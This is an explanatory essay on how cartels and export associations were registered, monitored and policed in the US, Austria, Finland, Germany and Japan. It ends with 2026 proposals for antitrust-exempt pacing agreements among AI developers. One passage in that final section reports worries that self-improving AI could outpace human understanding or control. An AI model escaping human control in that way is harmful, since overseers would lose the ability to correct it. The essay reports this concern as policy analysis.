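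In the third case, the US government accused five fertilizer producers of fixing prices and dividing up business on 11 sales to South Korea under the US foreign aid program, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States v. Concentrated Phosphate Export Ass'n* (1967). A Korean government agency had awarded nine of the contracts, and the US government the other two. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Phosphate Export Assn* (1968) that these sales were not export trade under the Act, even though the fertilizer went abroad, because American taxpayers paid for it and would have borne any overcharge.

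The Justice Department brought all three cases. None arose because a member had cheated the others, and none helped an association against a member that cheated.

### Did fear of lawsuits keep exporters away?

In 1930, at their peak, 57 export associations handled 19.5 percent of US exports. By 1971, 38 associations handled about 3.5 percent. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported these figures in *Clarifying Webb-Pomerene Act Needed To Help Increase U.S. Exports* (1973) and attributed the decline mainly to legal uncertainty. A chemical industry official told the auditors, "We won't mess with it because it's too risky." The Commerce Department had stopped promoting the Act because it did not want to encourage firms to form groups that the Justice Department might prosecute.

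Part of the uncertainty was about what counted as an export. Some members of the National Constructors Association, whose firms sold engineering plans and know-how, applied to form an association in 1967. The Justice Department tentatively took the view that the Act's phrase "goods, wares, or merchandise" did not include technology. The constructors gave up after spending two years and about $100,000. They estimated the lost exports at up to $2 billion a year, a figure GAO could not check.

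The FTC had reached a different conclusion in a 1967 review of the Act's first 50 years. According to a Justice Department letter that GAO printed, the review found that neither foreign cartels nor fear of prosecution explained why associations had dissolved. The FTC also saw no reason to expect the Act to become more important to US exports. Its findings are compatible with GAO's, since the FTC asked about associations that had existed, while GAO also spoke to firms that had never formed one. Fear of prosecution could have kept new associations from forming without breaking up old ones. But GAO's witnesses wanted a broader exemption, so they had reason to exaggerate how much the law held them back.

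### The 1982 certificate of review

Congress partly accepted the exporters' complaint. The Export Trading Company Act of 1982 left the older law in place and added a certificate of review, a document that gives named exporters limited antitrust protection for conduct they describe in advance. It covers services as well as goods. The procedure, which the U.S. Code sets out, has the following steps:

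1. The exporters send the Commerce Department a written description of what they plan to do, with information about their market.
2. Within seven days the department passes the application to the attorney general. Within ten days it publishes a notice that names the applicants and describes the conduct.
3. The two departments check that the plan will not substantially reduce competition at home or restrain a competitor's exports, unreasonably affect US prices, use unfair methods against other exporters, or send the goods back to the US market.
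4. The Commerce Department decides within 90 days, and can issue a certificate only if the attorney general agrees. Either department can add conditions.

Holders must promptly report relevant changes and file an annual update. If either department suspects that a holder no longer meets the standards, the Commerce Department must ask the holder for information, and it can revoke the certificate if the holder refuses to answer. After giving written notice and waiting 30 days, the Commerce Department has 60 days to revoke or narrow the certificate.

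As long as a certificate holder keeps to the certificate's terms, neither federal nor state authorities can bring an ordinary antitrust case over the conduct it covers. A private company that suffers harm can still sue, but it can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of the three times its loss that ordinary antitrust law allows. Under the U.S. Code, courts must also presume that conduct within the certificate is lawful. If the holder wins, the plaintiff pays the holder's legal costs.

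The attorney general can still sue to stop conduct that threatens clear and irreparable harm to the national interest. A certificate obtained by fraud is void from the beginning.

| | Webb-Pomerene association (1918) | Certificate of review (1982) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | None needed | Commerce Department, with the attorney general's agreement |
| Protected conduct | Any export agreement within the Act's limits | Only what the certificate specifies |
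| Certainty | Members may learn the limits in court | Members know in advance which conduct is covered |
| Disclosure to officials | Membership and founding documents, more on request | Planned conduct and market information, with annual updates |
| Response to a suspected violation | FTC advice, or a Justice Department suit without warning | Request for information, then revocation or narrowing |

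The certificate gives exporters far more certainty, and officials know from the start what the exporters intend to do. It is less clear that officials learn much afterward. The law protects applicants' confidential business information from release, and the Justice Department cannot use a civil investigative demand (an order to hand over evidence before a lawsuit) against a certificate holder that is the target of its investigation.

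The checks are also cheap. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, put its yearly cost at about $90,000 in salaries and $10,000 in other expenses in a 2024 filing, *Application for an Export Trade Certificate of Review*. It estimated that an application takes 32 hours to prepare and an annual report takes two. A report prepared in two hours can show that a company has joined or left the group, but it is unlikely to reveal that members have begun discussing their domestic prices. Officials probably depend on complaints from competitors and customers to learn about those discussions.

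### How many exporters use the two laws

There were 39 Webb-Pomerene associations when the 1982 Act passed. Levenstein and Suslow (2005), in *The Changing International Status of Export Cartel Exemptions*, found only six still registered. The FTC's *Webb-Pomerene Act Filings* show that in the autumn of 2004 alone, three film industry associations revoked their registrations and two others, in phosphate rock and UAN solutions (a liquid fertilizer), dissolved.

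The number of certificates has also fallen, from 153 in 2003 to 69 in 2024, when the agency expected about nine applications a year. But one certificate can cover many firms. The International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company* page reports that certificates have covered more than 2,000 companies over the life of the program, with exports under it of more than $20 billion a year. Many of those sales might have happened without a certificate.

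Levenstein and Suslow describe the response to the certificate as modest, which suggests that legal uncertainty was not the main obstacle to joint exporting. They cite several possible reasons. The dollar rose sharply in the 1980s, which made American goods more expensive abroad. No court had tested how far the certificate's protection reached, and firms were afraid to give the government confidential information. The last reason suggests that although exporters disliked legal uncertainty, they also disliked disclosing the information officials needed to remove it.

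### Which associations lasted

In *When Are Cartels Stable Contracts?* (1996), the economist Andrew Dick studied the contracts of Webb-Pomerene associations to see why some survived for decades and others broke up quickly. He found that the associations lasted longer when they covered most of their industry, sold to small buyers, and operated while prices were stable and demand was growing.

Associations also tended to be more stable if a common sales agency handled their exports. For example, the abrasives makers' association bought from its members in proportion to their shares in the association, paid them according to a cost formula, and sold abroad under a single brand. Its members had agreed, with some exceptions, to export only through it, so they had few foreign customers to offer secret discounts to. Such an agency reduces G, the gain from cheating in the compliance condition used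 earlier.

Leaving was also difficult. A member that gave notice in 1930 would have had to promise not to compete with the association until after 1956. These terms may explain some of the stability that Dick found, but firms that trust each other enough to share a sales agency might have stayed together anyway.

Associations that had side agreements with foreign competitors also tended to last longer. The court condemned agreements of this kind in the alkali case, so its ruling removed something that had apparently helped associations survive.

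Associations formed mainly to fix prices tended to be particularly unstable, because their prices attracted outsiders. The abrasives association regularly charged much more than its American competitors, whose share of US abrasives exports rose from 17.7 percent in 1929 to 39.7 percent in 1948. Some of that shift happened because the association's members supplied customers from their foreign factories instead of exporting from the US.

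Not every association was a cartel in the usual sense. Evenett and colleagues report Dick's finding that about 20 percent neither fixed prices nor divided markets, and cooperated only on promotion and marketing. The other 80 percent or so therefore fixed prices, divided markets or did both, but they may not have had enough market power to make foreign buyers pay more.

### Who protects foreign buyers?

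All the conditions in the two laws protect Americans, either as customers or as competing exporters. An association that overcharges buyers in Brazil breaks none of them unless it also affects the US market or another American exporter. The overcharge raises American export earnings, so critics argue that a government has little reason to police it. Brazilian authorities would have a reason, but the documents are in Washington. Levenstein and Suslow note the related complaint that large international companies use these exemptions more than the small firms governments say they created them for.

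Exporters reply that cooperation lowers their costs. The Joint Export Trade Alliance is a coalition of groups that use or know the two laws. Its submission *Immunities and Exemptions* (2005) argued that small firms can share market research and warehouses and get volume discounts on freight. According to the coalition, this lets them enter markets they could not reach alone, which gives foreign buyers more choice and lower prices. The coalition also said that if an association abuses its position, the importing country should enforce its own competition law.

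The coalition had an obvious interest in keeping the exemptions, but the savings are plausible, and Dick's 20 percent shows that firms can cooperate on marketing without fixing prices. But the exemptions also cover price agreements, which do not cut freight costs. The International Trade Administration advertises the chance to team up "to avoid rivalries in export markets". Alkasso and ICI kept their bargain over the US market out of the text they expected the FTC to see, which is evidence against the coalition's claim that exporters operate "in a fishbowl" and so could not secretly fix domestic prices.

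Leaving enforcement to importing countries works only if they can get evidence and have an authority strong enough to act on it. But repeal might not help them. The coalition pointed out that US antitrust law mostly does not reach conduct that affects only foreign markets, so firms could keep cooperating abroad without registering.

Other countries have moved in that direction. Levenstein and Suslow surveyed the laws of 55 countries and found that many had dropped explicit exemptions for export cartels and the duty to notify. Germany's annual export exemptions fell from 227 in 1972 to 36 in 1999, and the number in force in Japan fell from 180 in 1973 to none in 1999. These figures do not show that export cartels disappeared, because nobody counts the ones that no longer have to register. Levenstein and Suslow would prefer governments to agree to abolish the exemptions, or else to keep explicit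 ones and monitor the agreements jointly, so that the buyers' governments also see them.

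## What registered cartels in Austria and Finland wrote into their contracts

Registered cartels in Austria and Finland gave the authorities their contracts, including any clauses on quotas, reports and fines. They had much less reason to hide such terms than illegal cartels, which have to keep them secret. The routine filings of US export associations, by contrast, contain little about how members police each other.

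*Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2013) examined 109 Finnish manufacturing cartels. *Registered cartels in Austria* (Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues, 2017) examined 80 Austrian contracts between competitors.

### What the authorities did with the contracts

Finland's first cartel law took effect in 1958 and was meant to collect information about cartels, not to stop them. The new authority sent out thousands of inquiries and registered several hundred cartels in three years. At first a cartel had to register only if the authority contacted it, but from 1964 every cartel with a formal organization had to register. The authority asked for each contract and published basic information about the cartel in the official journal. Two of its directors general later wrote that intervention had seemed unnecessary even in clear-cut cases, and that cartel members had come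 to see registration as "a sign of acceptability".

Finnish cartels could not be sure that a court would enforce their contracts, and they hardly ever sued. The only known case, in the early 1980s, ended in an award of damages. Parliament responded with a 1988 law that made penalties in cartel contracts void, and cartels became illegal in 1993.

In Austria, a registered contract was legally binding, and members could enforce it through arbitration or the courts. Registration began in 1951, but the surviving files that Fink and colleagues used start in 1973. A cartel had to give the Cartel Court an economic justification. One professional judge and two lay judges, chosen by the chambers of commerce and labor, then decided whether to register it. The court never rejected a cartel for lack of economic justification, but it prohibited a few contracts as immoral, including a 1975 agreement to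 rig bids.

The Chamber of Labor, which represented employees, requested a review of 42 of the 80 contracts, but it often accepted a cartel as part of a wider compromise with business. Applicants changed 29 contracts during the process, in many cases only by shortening the term or reducing the payments between members.

A price committee run by business, labor and farm organizations also oversaw most of the registered cartels. Firms could apply once a year to raise prices, and the committee normally agreed if their costs had gone up. It had no procedure for lowering prices when costs fell, so the cement cartel's profit margin grew in the 1980s as energy became cheaper. Fink and colleagues conclude that the contracts mainly helped firms charge the approved maximum without undercutting each other. Japan's oil companies had been convicted for a similar agreement.

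### How Finnish cartels raised profits and dealt with cheating

The Finnish sample consists of nationwide cartels that registered between 1959 and 1988, generally the first in each industry. Hyytinen and colleagues checked every contract for 18 possible clauses. Six set out ways to raise profits, and the other 12 dealt with problems that could break up the cartel.

| Purpose | Possible clauses | Examples | Cartels with at least one |
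|---|---|---|---|
| Raising profits | 6 | Prices, market shares, promises not to compete | 105 |
| Preventing cheating | 4 | Monitoring, compensation, expulsion, fines | 57 |
| Running the cartel | 5 | Meetings, voting, settling disputes | 93 |
| New members and outsiders | 3 | Admission, supply from nonmembers, response to new competitors | 80 |

Nearly half of the contracts had no clause to prevent cheating. Only 15 percent provided for fines and 31 percent for expulsion. The plywood cartel was much stricter than most. Its members had to give their association "all information on sales, deliveries and production" twice a month, and an auditor had to certify the figures twice a year.

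The cartels used three main methods to raise profits. Sixty-three agreed on prices or related terms such as discounts, 42 agreed to specialize or not to compete, and 29 divided the market, for example by quota or territory. Specialization was mostly an alternative to price agreements, since only six cartels used both. Fourteen combined price agreements with market division.

Cartels that divided the market were more likely to have clauses against cheating (correlation 0.45). Those that specialized were less likely to have them (−0.37) but more likely to have clauses about new members or outsiders (0.26). This makes sense because a firm that has closed a production line cannot easily cheat, but a new competitor could still take its business.

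Differences in the cartels' size and products explain part of this pattern. Large cartels tended to fix prices and small ones to specialize, while 21 of the 29 that divided markets sold standardized goods. When Hyytinen and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences, most of the links between the cartels' methods of raising profits and their policing clauses weakened or disappeared. The link between dividing the market and clauses against cheating remained, at 0.33.

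A cartel could have a way to prevent cheating that its contract did not mention. Finland's two cement producers registered only one term, which divided the country into territories based on where their plants were. To cheat on a large scale, one of them would have had to build a plant in the other's territory, which would have been impossible to hide. The smaller producer reported a market share of 35 percent in 1959 and 32 to 36 percent in 1979. The match producers fixed prices for more than 40 years without a monitoring clause, and did not add one when they wrote a more formal contract in 1971.

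### Reports and audits in Austria

Austrian contracts contained more policing clauses. The table shows how many contracts had each type of clause. Most cartels combined several methods, so a contract can appear in more than one column. "Payment terms" covers rules on credit and cash discounts, which firms could otherwise use as hidden price cuts.

| Clause | Quotas (37) | Prices (41) | Payment terms (44) | Specialization (26) | All contracts (80) |
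|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | 35 | 24 | 25 | 15 | 46 |
| Reports on request | 34 | 31 | 36 | 18 | 61 |
| Compensation | 33 | 19 | 17 | 11 | 34 |
| Fines | 23 | 31 | 34 | 12 | 51 |
| Expulsion | 10 | 16 | 21 | 9 | 30 |

Almost every quota cartel required regular reports, because it needed sales or production figures to tell who had exceeded a quota. Of all the cartels with regular reports, 28 required members to report quantities. Only the cement cartel required cost reports. The others may not have needed them, since firms already had to justify cost increases to the price committee.

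Members usually reported to a cartel body rather than directly to their competitors. Of the 61 contracts that included reporting on request, only four had the information sent to every member, and those cartels had six members or fewer. More than half of the 80 cartels had a staffed office, and 28 provided for an independent auditor to investigate.

### How compensation removed the gain from cheating

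Thirty-three of the 37 quota cartels required compensation when members missed their quotas. Twenty-five used cash, 17 transferred customers or orders, 15 carried the difference over to the next period, and 8 had one member buy from another. Some contracts combined several of these methods. The carry-over resembles the deduction that Japan's steelmakers made from Sumitomo's quota.

The figures in this example are invented, because Fink and colleagues do not report what any cartel paid. Three firms together sell 10,000 tons at 100 schillings a ton. Each ton costs 60 schillings to make, so the profit is 40 schillings a ton. The cartel sets quotas as shares of total sales, and a member pays 40 schillings for each ton it sells above its quota. The money goes to members that sold less than their quotas.

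| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Quota in tons | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Tons sold | 5,600 | 2,700 | 1,700 |
| Profit before compensation | 224,000 | 108,000 | 68,000 |
| Compensation | −24,000 | +12,000 | +12,000 |
| Final profit | 200,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |

Each firm ends up with the profit it would have made by selling exactly its quota. If Firm A wins the extra 600 tons by secretly offering them at 95 schillings each, it makes only 35 on each ton and still has to pay 40. Its final profit is then 197,000 schillings, 3,000 less than if it had kept to its quota.

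Firm A pays the same amount for selling too much whether it cheated or was lucky, for example because a loyal customer expanded or a rival's machine broke down. The cartel therefore does not have to find out the reason or prove bad intent. This also makes mistaken price wars less likely.

More generally, selling x tons above the quota changes a firm's profit by

(m − t)x

where m is its profit on each extra ton before compensation and t is the compensation it pays per ton. If t is at least as large as m, the firm gains nothing by exceeding its quota. In the earlier compliance condition, this reduces G, the gain from cheating, to zero or below. If t is larger than m, the payment also works like a fine. At 50 schillings a ton, even a lucky Firm A would lose 6,000.

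Lowering the payment, as some cartels had to do during registration, could therefore change a firm's incentives. If Firm A paid only 25 schillings a ton, it would keep 15 on each extra ton sold at the full price, or 9,000 in all. A growing firm would have some reason to expand, but undercutting would also become profitable again. Even so, Fink and colleagues found that the shares set in the contracts changed only when a new firm joined.

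Compensation gives firms a reason to underreport their sales. Suppose Firm A reports 5,100 tons instead of 5,600. The cartel then believes that total sales were 9,500 tons, which makes Firm A's quota 4,750 and its excess only 350. Firm A pays 14,000 schillings instead of 24,000. Japan's oil refiners had underreported in this way. Fink and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a quota cartel can be designed so that members report truthfully, but they cannot tell whether Austrian members did.

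### Fines, deposits and exit

Only six of the 80 contracts set a specific fine for supplying false information, and 19 for refusing to supply information, compared with 50 for breaking the market rules. Having so few fines for lying looks like a gap, although auditors could check the figures and members could sue for breach of contract.

The fines were mostly small. In 2014 money, the highest maximum fine was about €75,000, and the median maximum among cartels that only fixed prices was just over €5,000. Cartels did not raise the amounts over time. Fink and colleagues infer that fines were probably not critical to enforcement.

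To make sure the cartel could collect fines, sixteen contracts required members to provide security in advance, usually a bill of exchange (a written promise to pay). In nine of these, the amount was unlimited because members handed over a blank bill. A firm could usually appeal against a fine, and in 62 cartels an arbitration panel made the final decision. If the dispute reached a court, the judge could reduce the fine.

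Quota cartels were less likely than price cartels to provide for expulsion. A likely reason is that an expelled member becomes an outsider.

Austrian law made it fairly easy to leave a cartel, which could not require more than six months' notice or penalize a firm for leaving. But 21 contracts, including 15 of the quota agreements, let the remaining members leave immediately once one firm had left. A firm that planned to leave and undercut its former partners therefore had to expect them to start competing at once. Joining was harder, since any change in membership required a new registration and the consent of all existing members. 28 of the contracts also required a cartel body to approve new members.

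### What the registers leave out

Neither study shows how often cartels applied these clauses. Fink and colleagues do not know how many fines the Austrian cartels imposed, and they warn that members may not have followed their contracts. A detailed clause is therefore only weak evidence that members solved a problem, though it is good evidence that they expected one.

Some cartels also stayed on a register after they had stopped operating. Officials removed the Finnish match cartel only after a member told the authority in 1986 that the association had been inactive "for a number of years". The median Austrian cartel was on the register for more than 15 years, but it may have operated for less time than that.

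Firms also had reasons to choose their words carefully. Austrian applicants cited job security more often than any other justification, in 35 percent of contracts, and the Chamber of Labor helped review them. In Finland, a maker of plywood boxes agreed in 1964 to stop production and stay out of the business for 15 years, in return for a royalty on its competitor's sales. Unlike the American alkali exporters, the two firms were open with officials. They disclosed the royalty but asked the authority not to publish that clause. The registers alone would not show whether Austrian or Finnish firms left anything out of the contracts they filed.

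Many agreements were never registered. Austria exempted cartels with less than 5 percent of the national market and less than 25 percent of the local one, and commentators said that other cartels often operated informally. Official statistics record only two criminal convictions for unregistered cartels in the period, so firms risked little by not registering. The cartels that did register may have been those that most wanted a binding contract, and may have needed more policing than the rest.

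This could be one reason why 64 percent of the Austrian contracts included fines, compared with 15 percent of the Finnish ones. But the Finnish cartels were also smaller, with a median of four members compared with seven in Austria, and the researchers classified the two countries' clauses differently, so the gap does not show that making contracts enforceable led cartels to add fines.

It is also uncertain how much the contracts of legal cartels reveal about illegal ones. *Legal and Illegal Cartels in the European Cement Industry* (Fink and Frübing, 2015) compares cases from Austria, Germany, Poland and Norway. It finds that legal and illegal cartels monitored members and exchanged information in similar ways, but differed substantially in how they responded to violations. The reporting clauses are therefore probably a better guide to illegal cartels than the fines are.

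## How the largest members shaped the agreements

Cartel members have to divide the benefits of their agreement, and large members may take more than their share. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Industrial Recovery* criticizes the American codes of 1933 to 1935 as the work of large corporations serving mainly themselves. Smaller AI developers raised a similar objection in 2026.

The charge is that large members control both the rules, such as prices, quotas and limits on new plants, and the monitoring, so they decide whose books an auditor examines and which violations lead to a penalty.

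### How the steel code assigned votes

The American Iron and Steel Institute, the industry's trade association, submitted the steel code in July 1933. The companies that signed it owned 90 percent of the country's pig iron and steel ingot capacity. The National Recovery Administration's *Code of Fair Competition for the Iron and Steel Industry* (1933) put the institute's directors in charge. *Time* reported that there were 32 directors and that the institute had chosen Eugene Grace of Bethlehem Steel as president and Tom Girdler of Republic Steel as vice president.

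Each company that signed had one vote for every $500,000 of products it delivered to American customers in the previous year, with a minimum of one. A company with $100 million in sales had 200 votes, and one with $1 million had two. Amendments needed 75 percent of all possible votes, so any company or group with more than a quarter could block them. Only the directors could propose an amendment, and they settled any question about how many votes a company had. Firms that did not sign had to obey the code but could not vote.

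The directors also ran the monitoring. They could demand sworn figures on production, sales and wages, and send accountants to check a company's books. If the accountants found a serious error, the company paid for the examination.

A company that signed the code and then sold below its filed price owed a penalty of $10 a ton. The money reduced the dues of members that had not committed the violation, in proportion to their votes, so when a small producer paid, its largest competitors gained the most. The directors could waive the penalty by a two-thirds vote if they thought the violation was innocent and that collecting the money would do little good.

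The code did limit the directors' power. They could not ask for trade secrets or customers' names. The head of the NRA and one or two appointees could attend the directors' meetings, read their records and make recommendations, and the president could cancel the code. But the appointees could not represent interests "antagonistic" to those of the steel companies, which might have ruled out someone who spoke for steel buyers.

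K. M. Simpson, the NRA official who recommended approving the code, found that it would not oppress small firms. Simpson expected its price rules to increase profits substantially, and proposed a 90-day trial because critics had protested the rules.

Codes in other industries had different arrangements from steel's. *NRA From Within* (Thompson, van Kleeck and Browder, 1934), a Communist pamphlet, claims that trade association executives made up most of the code authorities, but it gives no count.

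### The Darrow board

In March 1934 Roosevelt created the National Recovery Review Board to find out whether the codes promoted monopoly or oppressed small firms. Clarence Darrow, a famous lawyer, chaired it. The other members were a merchant, a manufacturer, a banker, the secretary of the retail druggists' association, and William Thompson, Darrow's former law partner.

*Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board* (Hannon, 2010) reports that Hugh Johnson, the head of the NRA, expected the board to report to him. Darrow turned down Johnson's offer of NRA staff and persuaded Roosevelt to let the board report directly to the president.

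In less than four months the board held 57 public hearings, reviewed 3,375 complaints and investigated 34 codes, which covered more than half of all workers under the codes. The board notified code authorities of its hearings and let them cross-examine witnesses.

The board's first report covered eight industries: steel, motion pictures, soft coal, cleaning and dyeing, retail fuel, ice, electrical manufacturing and rubber footwear. The board concluded that the codes promoted monopoly and hurt small firms. The motion picture code drew the most complaints. In its third report, the board wrote that virtually all 34 codes had given "the more powerful and more profitable interests" a chance to take control of an industry or extend the control they already had.

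In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Finance's *Investigation of the National Recovery Administration* (1935), Darrow explained how a code could favor large companies. A small tire maker could not afford to advertise nationally, so it sold through department stores and charged less than the famous brands. If a code made both charge the same price, Darrow argued, the large company would get the business.

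In the most notorious case, a New Jersey court in April 1934 fined Jacob Maged, an immigrant tailor, $100 and sentenced him to 30 days in jail for pressing a suit for 35 cents when the code minimum was 40. He served three days. The jail term presumably came from state law, since the federal Act punished code violations only with fines. The case shows that a minimum price could hurt a small business, but we can learn little from it about big companies, because the minimum probably protected other small shops.

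Johnson attacked the first report when the administration released it on 20 May. He wrote that the board had spent a few hours on one-sided testimony about codes that had taken the NRA days or weeks to negotiate. He also complained that the report made general accusations without identifying specific practices officials could correct. He asked Roosevelt to abolish the board.

Darrow had made these attacks easier by signing a separate statement, written by Thompson, that called for socialized ownership of industry. This contradicted the board's own report, which favored competition among private firms.

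Johnson was defending his own agency, but John Sinclair, the banker on the board, made much the same criticism. Sinclair refused to sign the first report and resigned, saying the board needed experts in code law and economic research. In a 1935 study that Hannon quotes, the Brookings Institution also judged the board poorly equipped to gather and analyze evidence, but thought it had been very important in drawing attention to problems with the codes.

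Darrow's testimony confirmed some of these weaknesses. The board could not compel anyone to testify. A steel company's lawyer walked out of a hearing, and the oil industry took part for only half a day. The board began with the largest codes because it expected to be shut down soon. When a senator asked for specific cases of harm, Darrow could not give definite ones from memory and mentioned letters the board had given to the NRA.

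The board's hearings support its conclusion that the codes gave powerful firms an opportunity, and so do the written voting rules in steel, which gave the largest companies that opportunity. But complaints about the biggest codes cannot show how common the harm was across all the codes.

In June 1934 the NRA announced a new policy on price fixing, which the board claimed would end the practices it had criticized. Thompson disagreed and resigned. As he pointed out, the policy did not apply to codes already in force, which by then covered almost every major industry. Roosevelt abolished the board at the end of the month.

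### Votes and quotas in German syndicates

Mine owners in the Ruhr, Germany's main coalfield, founded the Rhenish-Westphalian Coal Syndicate in 1893 to sell their coal jointly. Members voted in proportion to their quotas, as American steel companies later voted in proportion to their sales. After the members renewed the agreement in 1903, some large companies bought small mines, closed them and used the small mines' quotas to dig more coal elsewhere.

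An example with invented figures shows why both sides might agree to such a sale. The syndicate sells coal at 10 marks a ton. A small mine with a quota of 100,000 tons a year spends 9 marks on each ton, so it earns 100,000 marks a year. A larger mine with spare capacity can produce the same coal for 7 marks a ton, so it would earn 300,000 marks a year from the same quota. Any payment worth between 100,000 and 300,000 marks a year leaves both owners better off.

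In this example, the sale does not harm the small owner, and the industry produces its coal more cheaply. But customers still pay 10 marks, and the miners at the closed pit lose their jobs. The buyer also gains the small mine's votes, which can help it win a larger quota in the next negotiation. Votes probably mattered even more after 1919, when coal syndicates became compulsory and an outvoted company could no longer leave.

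In some industries, the government itself was the largest producer. Kronstein and Leighton note that the German government owned 90 percent of the country's aluminum industry and the French government owned much of the potash and phosphate industries. As an owner, a government could profit from the high cartel prices it was supposed to protect buyers from.

### Building ahead of the next cut in Japan

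A cartel that divides output according to capacity gives each member a reason to build more plant before the next cut. Suppose that five firms each have a capacity of 200 tons and agree to limit their total output to 800 tons, so each gets a quota of 160. In general, a firm's quota is

q = Qk/K

where Q is the permitted total, k the firm's capacity and K the capacity of the whole industry.

If one firm builds another 50 tons of capacity before the cut, its quota rises to about 190 tons and each rival's falls to about 152. The rivals then have the same reason to build. If all five add 50 tons, each quota returns to 160 tons, but the industry uses only 64 percent of its capacity instead of 80 percent.

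Some Japanese recession cartels could have had this effect. Iyori lists seven that limited the use of members' facilities. Four of these covered liner board and corrugating medium, the papers used to make cardboard boxes, with each industry having one cartel that began in 1965 and another that began in 1972. If every firm had to leave the same percentage of its machines idle, a firm that had expanded between the two cartels would have been allowed to run more machines under the second.

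Recession cartels were usually short, so few firms would have built a plant just to get a larger quota in one of them. The incentive to build was stronger where firms expected repeated cuts, or where capacity determined other benefits. Cotton mills, for example, received foreign currency to buy raw cotton based on how many spindles they had registered. But Japanese demand was also growing fast, which gave firms good reasons to expand without any cartel. It is therefore hard to say how much of the new capacity was due to quotas.

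Quotas based on past output favor firms that are already large, as Sumitomo complained in 1965. Even so, Japan's two biggest steelmakers lost market share during the 1960s. If they hoped production cuts would protect their position, the cuts did not do so for long.

A government could stop companies from racing to build plants by controlling new capacity, as Japan's oil law and the American steel code did. These limits prevented waste, but they also protected existing companies from new competitors and made it harder for small producers to catch up.

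### Export associations in concentrated industries

The US exemption for exporters became more useful for price fixing in 1924. *The Causes and Consequences of Webb-Pomerene Associations* (Whitney, 1993) explains that an association at first had to act as its members' selling agent abroad. After questions from silver producers, the FTC allowed associations simply to set members' export prices and divide orders among them.

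Whitney cites a study by Larson that classed only six of 47 associations as active, and found more activity in industries with a few large producers and standardized products. The exemption therefore seems to have been most useful to already concentrated industries. But a few large firms usually find it easier to agree on anything, so this does not show that the largest members exploited the smaller ones.

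### Cartels that small firms wanted

Most of Japan's legal cartels were agreements among small businesses. The laws that allowed them generally covered manufacturers with fewer than 300 workers or no more than 50 million yen in capital. Some of these laws gave members help against outsiders. Recession cartels, which were more important to big business, did not get this help.

The number of cartels can misrepresent their economic weight, however. In the 1963 survey that Iyori reports, cartels affected 12.5 percent of products with shipments of less than one billion yen, but 37 percent of those with more than 50 billion. Cartels were more common in the largest markets, although a large market can consist of many small firms, as parts of the textile industry did.

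Small American retailers also wanted protection. Independent druggists and grocers complained that chain stores attracted customers by selling some goods below cost, and retail codes restricted this. A minimum price protects firms from competitors who would charge less. It could help a small druggist whose prices were higher than a chain's, but it hurt Darrow's small tire makers, who needed to undercut famous brands.

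Some large, efficient firms would have done better without a cartel. Kronstein and Leighton describe a 1931 dispute over a wire cartel, in which the technically weaker members wanted the government to support existing prices. The stronger members stood to gain if prices collapsed, because they could then have taken control of the few remaining firms. That year, the German coal industry also asked the government to release it from its cartel obligations so that competition would force backward companies to reform or close.

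Alexander similarly describes small, high-cost producers outvoting efficient ones on the American codes. This seems to contradict the Darrow board, but the two accounts may describe different voting rules. Many small firms can outvote a few large ones if every firm has one vote, but a few large firms can outvote all the others when votes depend on sales, as they did in steel.

Small firms could also gain by staying outside the restrictions. Examples are the American abrasives makers that stayed out of the export association and the tiny Japanese cotton spinners that escaped MITI's controls.

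### Control of the rules and control of the monitoring

The evidence that large firms shaped the rules is fairly strong, at least in steel and coal, where the voting systems gave them more power. It does not show that they always got the rules they wanted. Small producers had the majority in some American industries, and in 1972 a MITI official told Japan's oil refiners to raise the quotas of two small companies.

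The evidence that large firms controlled the monitoring is weaker. Thompson and colleagues reprint the separate statement Darrow signed, which argued that code authorities controlled the fact-finding needed to expose their own monopolistic practices. It proposed giving that work to the Federal Trade Commission, which was independent of the industries. Under the steel code, company executives did have this kind of power over reports and audits, but the code does not show that they used it to punish small firms and spare large ones.

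Cases from other industries give mixed evidence on whether large members escaped punishment because of their size. Some German cartels did enforce their rules selectively, and the Cartel Court let members leave if managers had not disciplined everyone equally, but the unpunished members were not necessarily large. Large macaroni makers escaped prosecution because federal enforcement was weak, even though the head of their industry's code wanted them punished.

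Taylor found that most violators that came to the attention of the NRA's Litigation Division were small. Code authorities may have reported small firms more readily, but small firms also outnumbered large ones in many industries and found minimum wages harder to pay. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often large and small firms committed the same violation and what happened to each, which the NRA's complaint totals do not show.

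## Government-backed agreements proposed for AI developers in 2026

In 2026 the leading American AI developers asked the government to help them slow down together. They wanted the option of a pacing agreement, in which developers limit how fast they advance their most capable systems. The accord that six companies signed with President Donald Trump in September dealt with safety controls and set no limit on pace. By then, customers had sued four of the six, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down.

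### Testing agreements and a staff petition

In May developers agreed to let the US Commerce Department test models before release. Such agreements raise few antitrust questions, because each is between a company and the government rather than between competitors. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for the government to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

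The government was also holding back models on its own authority. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. The administration had few clear rules for doing this, but it did not need developers to agree among themselves.

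On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, perhaps faster than people can understand or control them.

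The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later but did not want a pause. Other experts told Nolan that the reason to involve the government was that a company slowing down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals.

### What the Banks-Schiff bill would allow

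Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption in July. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, companies could do two things without breaking antitrust law:

- exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, in good faith;
- agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI in order to reduce those risks, if they first send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

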